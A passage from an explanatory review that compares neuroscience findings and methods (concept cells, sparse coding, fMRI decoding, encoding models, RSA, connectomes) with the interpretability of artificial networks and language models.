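| Electrode in tissue, slow signal | Voltage from nearby currents | About 8,000 to 1.7 million | Milliseconds | Which cells and inputs contributed |
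| Electrode in tissue, combined spikes | Spikes of nearby cells | About 60 to 1,700 | Milliseconds | How many cells fired, and which |
| High-density probe | Spikes at hundreds of sites | One after sorting, with hundreds recorded at once | Under a millisecond | Which cell fired each spike |
| Calcium imaging | Brightness of a protein in the cell | One, with thousands recorded at once | Tenths of a second to seconds | When each cell fired |
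| Activations of an artificial network | The value of every unit | One unit, with all recorded at once | Every step of the calculation | What the value represents |

### Place cells and grid cells

The clearest examples of single cells with a readable code come from navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus. One place cell shows only whether the rat is near one spot, but a group can show where the rat is. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 73 to 148 hippocampal cells at a time and used their activity to predict the rats' movements accurately. When the rats explored a new area, the cells soon developed a code for it, while the code for the familiar area hardly changed.

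In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. One cell's firing doesn't indicate which of these places the animal is at, but the combined firing of cells with different spacings can. On a straight track, the combined pattern from groups with spacings of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres would repeat only after six metres.

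In 2020 Robinson and colleagues tested whether animals use the location information in place cells. They trained mice to lick for a reward at one place in a virtual environment, then used light to activate a small number of place cells chosen for the locations they represented. This changed where the mice licked, which is good evidence that the brain uses place cells, at least in this task.

### Concept cells in patients

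In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, in eight people with epilepsy as they looked at pictures of people, places, animals and objects. The team recorded 993 units, each of which was one cell or a few that the researchers couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded to varied images of the same person or thing. The best known are the Halle Berry cell mentioned earlier and one that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston.

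*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) compares these concept cells with features in language models, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison is reasonable, but researchers found the Golden Gate feature as a direction across many units and the human examples in single cells.

Concept cells are very unlikely to be grandmother neurons in the strict sense. The researchers recorded about 50 units in a typical session, and the medial temporal lobe contains roughly a billion neurons. If only one of those neurons represented Halle Berry, the chance of finding it in a session would be about one in 20 million. Quian Quiroga and colleagues later estimated that up to two million cells respond to a given concept, and that each of them probably responds to dozens of other concepts. This is still a sparse code, because two million cells are only about 0.2 per cent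 of the neurons in the region.

Single cells outside this region can also be selective for meaning. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) found that the firing of some human cells depended on the meanings of the words people were hearing (*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*).

### Mixed selectivity and high-dimensional activity

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex have no such tidy description. They respond to combinations of what an animal sees, remembers and has to do. These mixtures make it possible for later cells to compute things that pure responses would not allow. Suppose $a$ is 0 in one task and 1 in another, $b$ is 0 for a cup and 1 for a ball, and the animal should press a lever for the ball in the first task and for the cup in the second. The output should then be 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they match. No weighted sum of $a$, $b$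 and a constant can do this, because the two cases that need a 1 must add up to the same total as the two that need a 0. If another cell fires only when both $a$ and $b$ are 1, its activity is $ab$, and a simple sum gives the right answer:

$$y = a + b - 2ab$$

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this benefit in recordings of 237 prefrontal cells from monkeys. The monkeys had to remember which two objects they had seen and in what order, and either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. There were 24 combinations of task and sequence. The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the activity by counting the ways a weighted sum of the cells' responses could sort these 24 conditions. Dimensionality was close to its maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes. The drop came from the nonlinear mixtures, like $ab$ in the example.

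That result links the code to behaviour, but it is a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could have disrupted both the cells' activity and the answer. The number of conditions also limits how many dimensions the experiment can detect, because 24 average patterns can span at most 24 dimensions, even if the brain uses more.

In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues avoided such a low ceiling by showing mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 cells in the visual cortex with calcium imaging. They showed each image twice and analysed only the part of the response that repeated, which removed much of the random variation. They then divided the responses into principal components, which are independent patterns of activity ordered by how much of the variation each explains. The variance of the $n$th component was roughly proportional to $1/n$.

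If this rule held exactly across 2,800 components, the first ten would account for 34 per cent of the variance and the first hundred for 61 per cent. Researchers often display population activity by plotting only the two or three largest components, which would therefore miss most of the response. Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly than this, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the activity. The code seems to spread information over about as many dimensions as it can without becoming so sensitive to small changes.

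In 2024 Manley and colleagues imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the number of dimensions they could detect kept growing with the number of cells they recorded. Sixteen dimensions related to the animal's behaviour contained half of the variance. Most of the others could be measured reliably but had no obvious connection with anything the mouse saw or did, so the researchers could not say what they represented.

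### Sparse coding and the first dictionaries

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed an explanation for the responses of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Each of these cells responds best to an edge or bar at one angle in one small part of the visual field. They suggested that such cells describe natural scenes with as little activity as possible. Their model rebuilds a small image $I$ from a list of patterns $\phi_i$, each present with strength $a_i$, and it looks for the patterns that minimise

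$$E = \sum_{p}\Big[I(p) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(p)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

Here $p$ runs over the pixels and $S$ is a penalty that favours having most strengths close to zero. Olshausen and Field trained the model on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of nature. The patterns became short edges at various positions, angles and sizes, much like the stimuli that simple cells prefer. The match is more impressive because they used no brain recordings in training. But it doesn't prove that the visual cortex minimises this quantity, because other methods for finding statistically independent patterns in natural images also produce edges.

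Engineers call the list of patterns a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has almost the same objective, with a language model's activation vector in place of the image, the columns of the decoder in place of the patterns, and feature strengths in place of $a_i$. The main practical difference is that Olshausen and Field's model searches for the best strengths for each image, while an autoencoder calculates them in one step. The results are also harder to check in a language model, because nobody has an independent list of its features. Olshausen and Field could compare their dictionary with real simple cells because physiologists already knew what those cells responded to.

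### Decoding language from MRI

Functional MRI takes an image about every two seconds, which covers about five words of ordinary speech. *MindAlign* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to reliable word-by-word decoding. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues therefore tried to find a passage whose meaning fitted the recording. In their experiment, described in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the team fitted a separate decoder for each person.

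The decoder looks for the words $w$ that best explain the brain response $R$:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w}\; p(R \mid w)\,p(w)$$

A language model gives $p(w)$, the probability of a candidate word sequence $w$, which is high for plausible English. A second model, fitted to the listener's earlier scans, predicts the brain response to each candidate and gives $p(R \mid w)$, the probability of the recorded response $R$ given that candidate. When one listener heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It also produced rough descriptions of silent films, and its output was good enough to identify which of five short stories someone was imagining.

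Decoding language from brain recordings recovers much more of the meaning than of the wording. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) compares three decoders on recordings from Huth's laboratory. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 97 per cent for Tang's decoder and about 95 per cent for the two later ones.

A fluent language model can also hide a decoder's failure to read brain activity. Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected brain scans to a small Llama model, which picked the right text from 100 options 43 per cent of the time. It did almost as well when they replaced the scans with zeros, so nearly all the decoder's apparent success had come from the language model. Tang's results are harder to dismiss in this way. His decoder failed when listeners ignored the story and named animals or silently told themselves a different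 story, even though its language model had not changed.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tried to limit the language model's influence when decoding videos that six people watched. He used linear decoders to predict features of each video's caption from brain activity, then searched for a sentence with matching features. The sentences were accurate enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, and the method also worked without activity from the brain's language network. The decoded features matched the sentences better than they matched shuffled versions of the same words, so he concluded that the brain activity represents how the things in a scene are related.

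This conclusion is less secure than the identification result. A linear decoder's output is essentially a weighted sum of the features it was trained on. Those features came from well-formed captions, so the decoder would probably favour normal word order even if the brain activity contained little more than a list of objects. A better test would use pairs of videos in which the same things swap roles, such as a dog chasing a child and a child chasing a dog.

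### Sampling, tasks and unused information

In all these studies, researchers choose which cells to record, which conditions to test and which variables to decode. Even a recording of 10,000 neurons covers only about one in 7,000 of those in a mouse's brain. The sample is not random, because electrodes are more likely to pick up large cells that fire often. In 2005 Olshausen and Field estimated that neuroscientists could account for only about 15 per cent of what the primary visual cortex does, partly because so much of the evidence came from cells that were easy to find. Studies of concept cells have the same bias, since a cell that responds to one person in a million would almost certainly not respond in a session with 100 pictures.

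An experimenter can also find only the codes that the experiment tests for. If a rat only runs around a box, a cell that responds to position looks like a pure place cell, even if it would also respond to other things. In another 2019 study, Stringer and colleagues recorded the visual cortex of mice that sat in darkness or watched images. Much of the activity that might have looked like random noise followed the animals' running and facial movements, a link that a study tracking only the images would have missed. This activity continued when images appeared, and the responses to the images added to it.

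A decoder may also read information that the brain doesn't use. By most measures, Tang's decoder did much better than chance even with data from just one of three language regions. The brain may use each region's representation of the story, or some regions may contain traces of it that nothing later depends on. Even a decoder that works across different kinds of input may not be reading a common representation. According to a review published with *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, people may picture a scene when they read about it, or describe a picture to themselves. The same decoder would then work for both, even if the brain had no common representation of them. Changing the activity of chosen cells, as in Robinson's experiment, could help to show what the brain uses, but nobody can do this to the pattern behind a sentence in a person's brain.

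### Why single cells may be interpretable at all

If information is distributed over many dimensions, we might not expect any single cell to have a clear meaning. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few physical limits on brains explain why some cells do. A network has symmetries, which are changes to its units that leave its computation the same. For example, someone could double a unit's activity and halve its outgoing weights, rotate the activity of a group of units and adjust their connections, or swap two units along with their connections. In a purely mathematical network, there need be no reason to prefer one version over another, but in a brain some versions require more resources than others or are impossible.

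Spikes and strong synapses use energy, so the brain can't freely scale activity up or down. Long fibres take up space and energy, so it is more efficient to place cells with similar responses close together, and cells can't be freely exchanged. Rotation matters most for interpretation, because it turns cells that each represent one thing into cells that represent mixtures. Firing rates can't be negative, which rules out rotation.

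Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this with two cells that represent two independent variables. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the energy cost is the average of $r_1^2 + r_2^2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the firing rates. With one cell for each variable, $r_1 = x_1$ and $r_2 = x_2$, the cost is 0.67. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees and add the smallest constant that keeps both rates from going negative:

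$$r_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{\sqrt2}$$

These cells carry the same information, but their energy use is 1.17, or 75 per cent more. If firing rates could be negative, both codes could be centred on zero and would use the same amount of energy, 0.17. The combination of a penalty on energy use and a floor at zero therefore favours one variable per cell. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) reports the same effect in trained networks. The units split into one group for what an object was and another for where it was when both constraints applied, while each unit responded to both what and where when the constraints were removed.

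The same costs can also produce mixed cells. In the example, all combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur, so they fill a square. If extreme values of one variable occur only with middling values of the other, the combinations fill a diamond. The rotated code, with its constants adjusted, then costs 0.33, compared with 0.58 for the code with one variable per cell. Whittington and Dorrell say that pure cells emerge only when the combinations are sufficiently "square", and use this to explain why grid patterns sometimes warp towards rewards. The theory is therefore compatible with both grid cells and mixed selectivity, but testing it requires knowing how the relevant variables vary together in the animal's life.

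If Whittington and Dorrell are right, the responses of single cells can help to reveal the algorithm a brain uses. They point out that place cells and grid cells look very similar when researchers reduce their activity to a few principal components, although the individual cells behave quite differently. They admit that this example is slightly unfair to population-level analysis, because other analyses of the whole population would tell the two apart.

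The argument also helps explain why single entries of a transformer's running vector are hard to interpret. These entries can be negative, so they lack the floor at zero that would rule out the rotations described earlier. Whittington and Dorrell think the brain may be easier to interpret than researchers often assume. But their two-cell example has as many cells as variables. When features outnumber units, as they do in superposition, neither a penalty on energy use nor a floor at zero can prevent mixed responses.

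Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers often know what problem the animal is solving. They note that in vision, researchers often don't know the task, let alone the algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether a cell that appears to mix two variables really does, or whether it represents a single variable that nobody has thought to test.

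## Comparing representations in networks and brains

When researchers don't know which variables to test, they can train an artificial network on a similar task and use its activations as candidates. If the activations resemble the activity in a brain region, the network may be a useful hypothesis about what that region does. Resemblance is hard to define, however, because the two systems have different numbers of units and there is no set way to match a unit in one with a cell in the other.

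### Predicting responses from activations

An encoding model predicts brain recordings from a network's activations. Researchers present the same images or sentences to the network and to people or animals. For each stimulus $s$, they take the activations $x_s$ of one layer and the response $y_s$ of one voxel, electrode or cell. They then find the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_s (y_s - \beta\cdot x_s)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

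The first term measures the prediction error and the second penalises large weights. This method is called ridge regression. Without the penalty, the weights could fit every response exactly, including the noise, because a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 units and one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences.

Researchers score the model on stimuli that they left out of the fit. Some use the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use

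$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}}}$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}}$ is the mean squared error from always guessing the average response in the training data. A model that does no better than this guess scores zero.

No model can score perfectly, because the same stimulus produces a slightly different response each time. Researchers therefore estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's score by it. They can base the estimate on repeated presentations of the same stimulus, or on how well other people's recordings predict one person's. The normalised score can be high even when the model's predictions are quite weak. For example, if the ceiling is a correlation of 0.32 and a model reaches 0.24, its normalised score is 75 per cent.

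### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. For each system, researchers calculate how far apart the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli are, and then correlate the two sets of distances:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert, \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D^{\text{network}}_{ij},\, D^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big) \text{ over all pairs}$$

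Suppose two network units respond to a dog with (1, 1), a cat with (4, 1) and a car with (1, 5). Suppose also that three brain cells respond to the same dog, cat and car with (1, 1, 6), (1, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 8).

| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 3 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 9 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96. Many studies correlate ranks instead, which gives 1 here because the pairs are in the same order in both columns. Three pairs would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so real studies use many more stimuli, such as a hundred images, which give 4,950 pairs.

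A network and a brain can produce matching tables even if they respond to different properties. If all the animals in a set of photographs stand on grass and all the cars on tarmac, a system that detects only the ground could produce much the same table as one that recognises animals. In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (2024), Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues ran simulations and obtained high RSA scores for pairs of systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways. They argue that commonly used image sets probably contain confounds of this kind.

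### Image networks and monkey visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) did much to establish this approach with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects against unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, and from 128 sites in V4, which provides most of IT's input.

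The team tested thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every part of an image. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 for randomly chosen networks and 0.78 for networks optimised for categorising. The researchers then searched for a more capable network, using other objects and backgrounds but no brain data. The top layer of the resulting network predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted V4 responses best, at 51.7 per cent.

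One control was a hypothetical model that was given the category of every object. It predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4, so the network's fit to the brain didn't arise just because both separate categories such as cars and faces. This is good evidence that training for a task can produce features resembling those in the brain, although the network left about half of the explainable variance unexplained.

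Researchers later found a similar match at an earlier stage of vision. Cadena and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, predicted 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance in the primary visual cortex from the fifth of a network's 16 convolutional layers. From the first layer, they predicted only 31 per cent. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA to compare 37 models with human brain scans and monkey cell recordings. They also found that better-performing models were more similar to IT.

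### Language models and recordings of people

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of human recordings. GPT-2 XL reached close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on MRI scans of ten people reading short passages and on electrode recordings from five people reading sentences, but 32 per cent on scans of five people listening to stories.

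These percentages are relative to a low ceiling, so they make the predictions look more accurate than they were. The ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, so even a perfect normalised score would account for only about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. For the stories the ceiling was 0.20, so GPT-2 XL's correlation was about 0.06, which accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance. By comparison, recordings from monkey IT can have a ceiling of 0.82.

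Models that predicted the next word more accurately had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), while performance on a set of other language tasks was not related to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. But a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80 per cent of the variation in brain scores between models unexplained, and a model that predicts words well may also represent meaning and grammar well. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that training consistently raised the brain scores of three types of model, but that a model's error at predicting words was a poor guide to its brain score.

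Untrained models also did surprisingly well. GPT-2 XL with random weights averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling across the three sets. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer's architecture might be somewhat brain-like.

### How shuffled data inflated the scores

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings, concentrating on the passages. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. Most passages have four sentences, so with 80 per cent of sentences in the training set, a test sentence from such a passage has a 99 per cent chance of having at least one other sentence from that passage in the training set. Brain scans taken close together tend to be similar, so a model can score well just by linking neighbouring sentences.

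To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a model with no information about language. It gave each passage its own pattern and made the values for neighbouring sentences similar. With shuffled data, it predicted the scans better than GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other. Some of this similarity between neighbouring sentences may come from their shared topic rather than slow changes in the signal, but either way a high score doesn't require a language model.

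The shuffling also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest. The early and late layers did with shuffled data, but the middle layers did when the researchers kept each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set.

When the passages were kept whole, a sentence's word count and its position in the passage fully explained the scores of untrained GPT-2 XL. An untrained network can represent both. Its first MLP layer tends to add a positive amount to every token's vector, so the sum over a sentence grows with its length. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. The explanation for length may not fully apply to the scores of Schrimpf and colleagues, because it depends on summing over tokens and they used only the last token of each sentence. But the result removes most of the reason to think that an untrained transformer is brain-like.

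For the trained model, sentence length, position and fixed vectors for individual words explained most of the score. Representations of sentence structure and of a word's sense in context added a little. The match therefore partly reflects meaning, but little of it comes from the processing of context that distinguishes a transformer from a list of word vectors.

*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, a 2025 preprint, extends the criticism to many more models and methods, and singles out shuffled data as a source of influential but spurious findings. Other results suggest that the resemblance isn't wholly an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that correlations between language models and brain scans remain with fewer dimensions and other measures of similarity. The correlations appear only for models trained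 on human language, which rules out explanations that would apply to any large network. However, a model trained on human language could still owe much of its score to individual words.

### Different models, similar scores

Brain scores do little to separate good models from bad ones. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) write that networks with very different designs and training now match brain recordings about equally well, especially when researchers fit flexible weights between the networks and the recordings. They also write that recent scores rarely reach the noise ceiling, and that improving a network's performance no longer reliably improves its match to the brain. In 2014, by contrast, networks that were better at object recognition also predicted IT better.

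Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that best fits a set of data is the one that generated it. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to generate a set of artificial judgements, and fitted all 20 models to each set. The model that had generated a set did not always fit it best. The study used behaviour instead of brain recordings, but encoding models involve the same kind of flexible linear fit.

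Researchers can make the comparison stricter by comparing a network with several brain regions at once. If activity in region A of the human brain resembles activity in region B much more than activity in region C, a network layer that matches A should also match B better than C. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that these patterns of similarity between regions are very stable from person to person, but that even top-ranked vision models often fail to reproduce them. Models that matched a single region equally well differed sharply on this test. The ranking of models also depends on which measure researchers choose, so a lead on one benchmark isn't strong evidence that a model works like the brain.

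Even a perfect score would leave the mechanism unknown. Serre and Pavlick compare such models with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the motion of the planets accurately from a false theory. Similarly, networks trained on simulated orbits predicted them well but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that the networks had not learned the law governing the orbits.

### Strong and weak features

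Most measures of similarity give more weight to features that cause more variation in activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead. It describes a small network trained to report two independent features of its input. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs could detect it, and the other required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

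A simplified calculation shows how this affects RSA. Let the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the network represent them as $(3e, h)$. A later stage can read both features from the signs of the two numbers. Stimuli that differ only in $h$ are 2 apart, those that differ only in $e$ are 6 apart, and those that differ in both are about 6.3 apart. Over the four possible stimuli, these distances correlate at 0.998 with the distances in a system that represents only the easy feature, but at −0.44 with those in a system that represents only the hard feature, even though the network computes both features equally accurately.

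The same thing happened in trained networks. Those that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another. A language model and a brain region with a high similarity score may therefore share a few simple, strongly represented features and differ in much of the rest.

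The imbalance comes partly from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and these remain more strongly represented. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several quite different ways, so two networks may solve the same problem with patterns that no linear fit can map onto each other.

This is a problem for noise ceilings based on other people's recordings. If two people compute something in different ways, one person's recordings won't predict that part of the other's, and that part will count as noise. A model could then score 100 per cent without representing what that part reflects. Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that in language comprehension, a few dimensions shared between people leave most of the reliable variance within each person unexplained.

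In principle, a system's representations can reveal nothing about what it is computing. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so someone without the key could record every step and learn nothing about the values. This is generally too slow to be practical, and nobody has suggested that brains do it. The less extreme imbalance is more relevant, because Lampinen and colleagues found it in transformers and convolutional networks too. It is not yet known whether brains have the same imbalance.

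### Using a network to control neurons

A more demanding test is to use a network to change what neurons do. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded from V4 in macaques and fitted an encoding model for each recording site. They then adjusted the pixels of an image $I$ in small steps to increase the predicted response $\hat{y}$ at a chosen site:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial I}$$

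This is gradient ascent, applied to the image instead of the weights. The resulting images looked like strange textures, yet many produced stronger responses at their target sites than any of the natural images had. Other images were designed to excite one site while keeping activity at the others low, and these partly worked even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene.

This is better evidence than a high score on more photographs, because the model had to predict responses to images unlike those used to fit it. But Bosch and colleagues cite recent work in which networks predicted responses to natural scenes well but failed on synthetic images. The monkey experiment changed the input to the brain rather than a representation inside it, so it doesn't show that the network and the monkey process the image by the same steps.

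Interventions can also miss features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use the same methods, which favour strong signals, to choose what to manipulate. Manipulating one feature strongly may also override the contribution of others, so that the manipulated feature appears to be the only cause of a behaviour.

### Do capable systems converge?

Many different networks may resemble one another and the brain because they are all approaching the same representation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks come closer to a single statistical model of reality as they become larger and learn from more data and tasks. To test this, they checked whether images close together in a vision network had captions close together in a language model. More capable language models matched vision networks better, though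 the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1.

Bosch and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that representations are universal. They borrow the term *Umwelt*, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used for the part of the world that a particular animal can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the color red. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems share representations to the extent that they share senses, goals, experience and physical limits. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs people took or text people wrote, and often from categories people named. On this view, it isn't surprising that the networks resemble human brains and one another.

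Both sides accept that systems share some representations, and they disagree mainly about how to explain the differences. If there is one best representation, the differences should be errors that shrink as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are systematic and useful. For example, predators and prey need different visual acuity, and image networks tend to rely on texture while people rely more on shape.

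This evidence counts against the claim that all systems already share one representation, but less clearly against Huh and colleagues' prediction about more capable systems. They could reply that a network relying on texture still has more to learn. They also accept that their hypothesis can hold strictly only when different kinds of input carry the same information, so the bee's ultraviolet vision isn't a counterexample. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, almost any similarity could come from a shared constraint and almost any difference from a separate one, so it is hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which constraints matter.

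Training networks on very different input and goals could help settle the question. Researchers could train some networks on the echoes a bat hears, with the goal of catching insects, and others on photographs. Convergence predicts that the two groups will represent the shapes and positions of objects in increasingly similar ways as the networks become larger and more capable. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that the echo networks will remain a separate group and match brain recordings from bats better than those from people. It also predicts that echo networks trained from different random starting weights will differ from the photograph networks in the same ways. If the differences were errors, they would vary from one echo network to the next. The comparison would need a measure that detects weak features as well as strong ones. Otherwise the two groups might look alike because both strongly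 represent object size.

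## What a complete wiring diagram or parameter file reveals

Recordings and similarity scores miss much of what a system does, so researchers want complete maps. Complete access could let them predict the system's behaviour by running a copy, control it by changing its parts, or explain it with a description much shorter than the system itself. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

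### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. A program using this map could simulate every transistor and wire well enough to start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

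An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. It has registers that hold numbers and adders that combine them. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead to anything like this description.

They began with lesions, forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damaging any one of another 200 stopped two, and damaging any one of another 186 stopped only one. The other 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that mattered to only one game do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that the game happened to need while it was starting. Someone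 who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that they are dedicated to a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

The researchers then treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared every transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors had neat tuning curves, like those of cells in the visual cortex, but the researchers knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over small regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's, which revealed some real influences but missed others.

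Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter, but finding them does little to explain how the chip computes.

The chip ought to be easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time, and allows any experiment. But the test was unfair to the methods in some ways. A game's instructions are in its cartridge, so no transistor in the chip could have contained Donkey Kong, whereas a brain's connections do seem to store what it has learned. Forcing a transistor to stay on is also more like making a cell fire constantly than like removing it. And the researchers could only watch the games start; they say lesions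 would have told them more if they could have chosen which instruction the chip was running. The study is good evidence that these methods can produce tidy but misleading results, but weaker evidence that they fail as badly in brains.

### From 302 nerve cells to a cubic millimetre of cortex

A connectome is a map of nerve cells and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the map of an adult fruit fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years.

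| Map | Nerve cells | Chemical synapses | Evidence on which synapses excite and which inhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system (1986) | 302 | About 5,000, plus 2,000 onto muscles | Separate chemical and genetic studies |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly (2024) | 139,255 | About 50 million | Software that identifies the transmitter from images |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (2025) | Roughly 80,000, among 200,000 cells of all kinds | About 520 million | Mostly the shape of the cell |

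John White and colleagues traced the worm's connections largely by hand, and the FlyWire consortium produced the fly map. In 2025 Berg and colleagues reported a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons. The MICrONS project, which mapped the mouse tissue, also used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched films. By comparing the recordings with the wiring, researchers found that excitatory cells with similar visual preferences were more likely to be connected. The mouse map covers only about a thousandth of the neurons in a mouse's brain, and many of its cells have connections that continue outside it.

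These maps leave out much that affects how signals travel. A program can identify a fly neuron's transmitter from images with about 94 per cent accuracy, but the transmitter's effect depends on the receiving cell's receptors. Glutamate, for example, usually excites cells in mammals but often inhibits them in flies. The number and size of synapses roughly indicate a connection's strength, but not how reliably the synapses release their transmitter. The images also don't show which ion channels a cell has, and these determine whether it fires once, in bursts or continuously. The fly map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells.

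Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and neuropeptides, are chemicals that can change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring, and some act between cells that have no synapse connecting them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm, whose wiring had been mapped nearly four decades earlier. They activated single neurons with light while recording others, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often spread differently from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some passed between neurons with no direct connection, and in many of these cases the evidence pointed to neuropeptides. The measured influences also predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the wiring did.

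### Predicting activity from wiring

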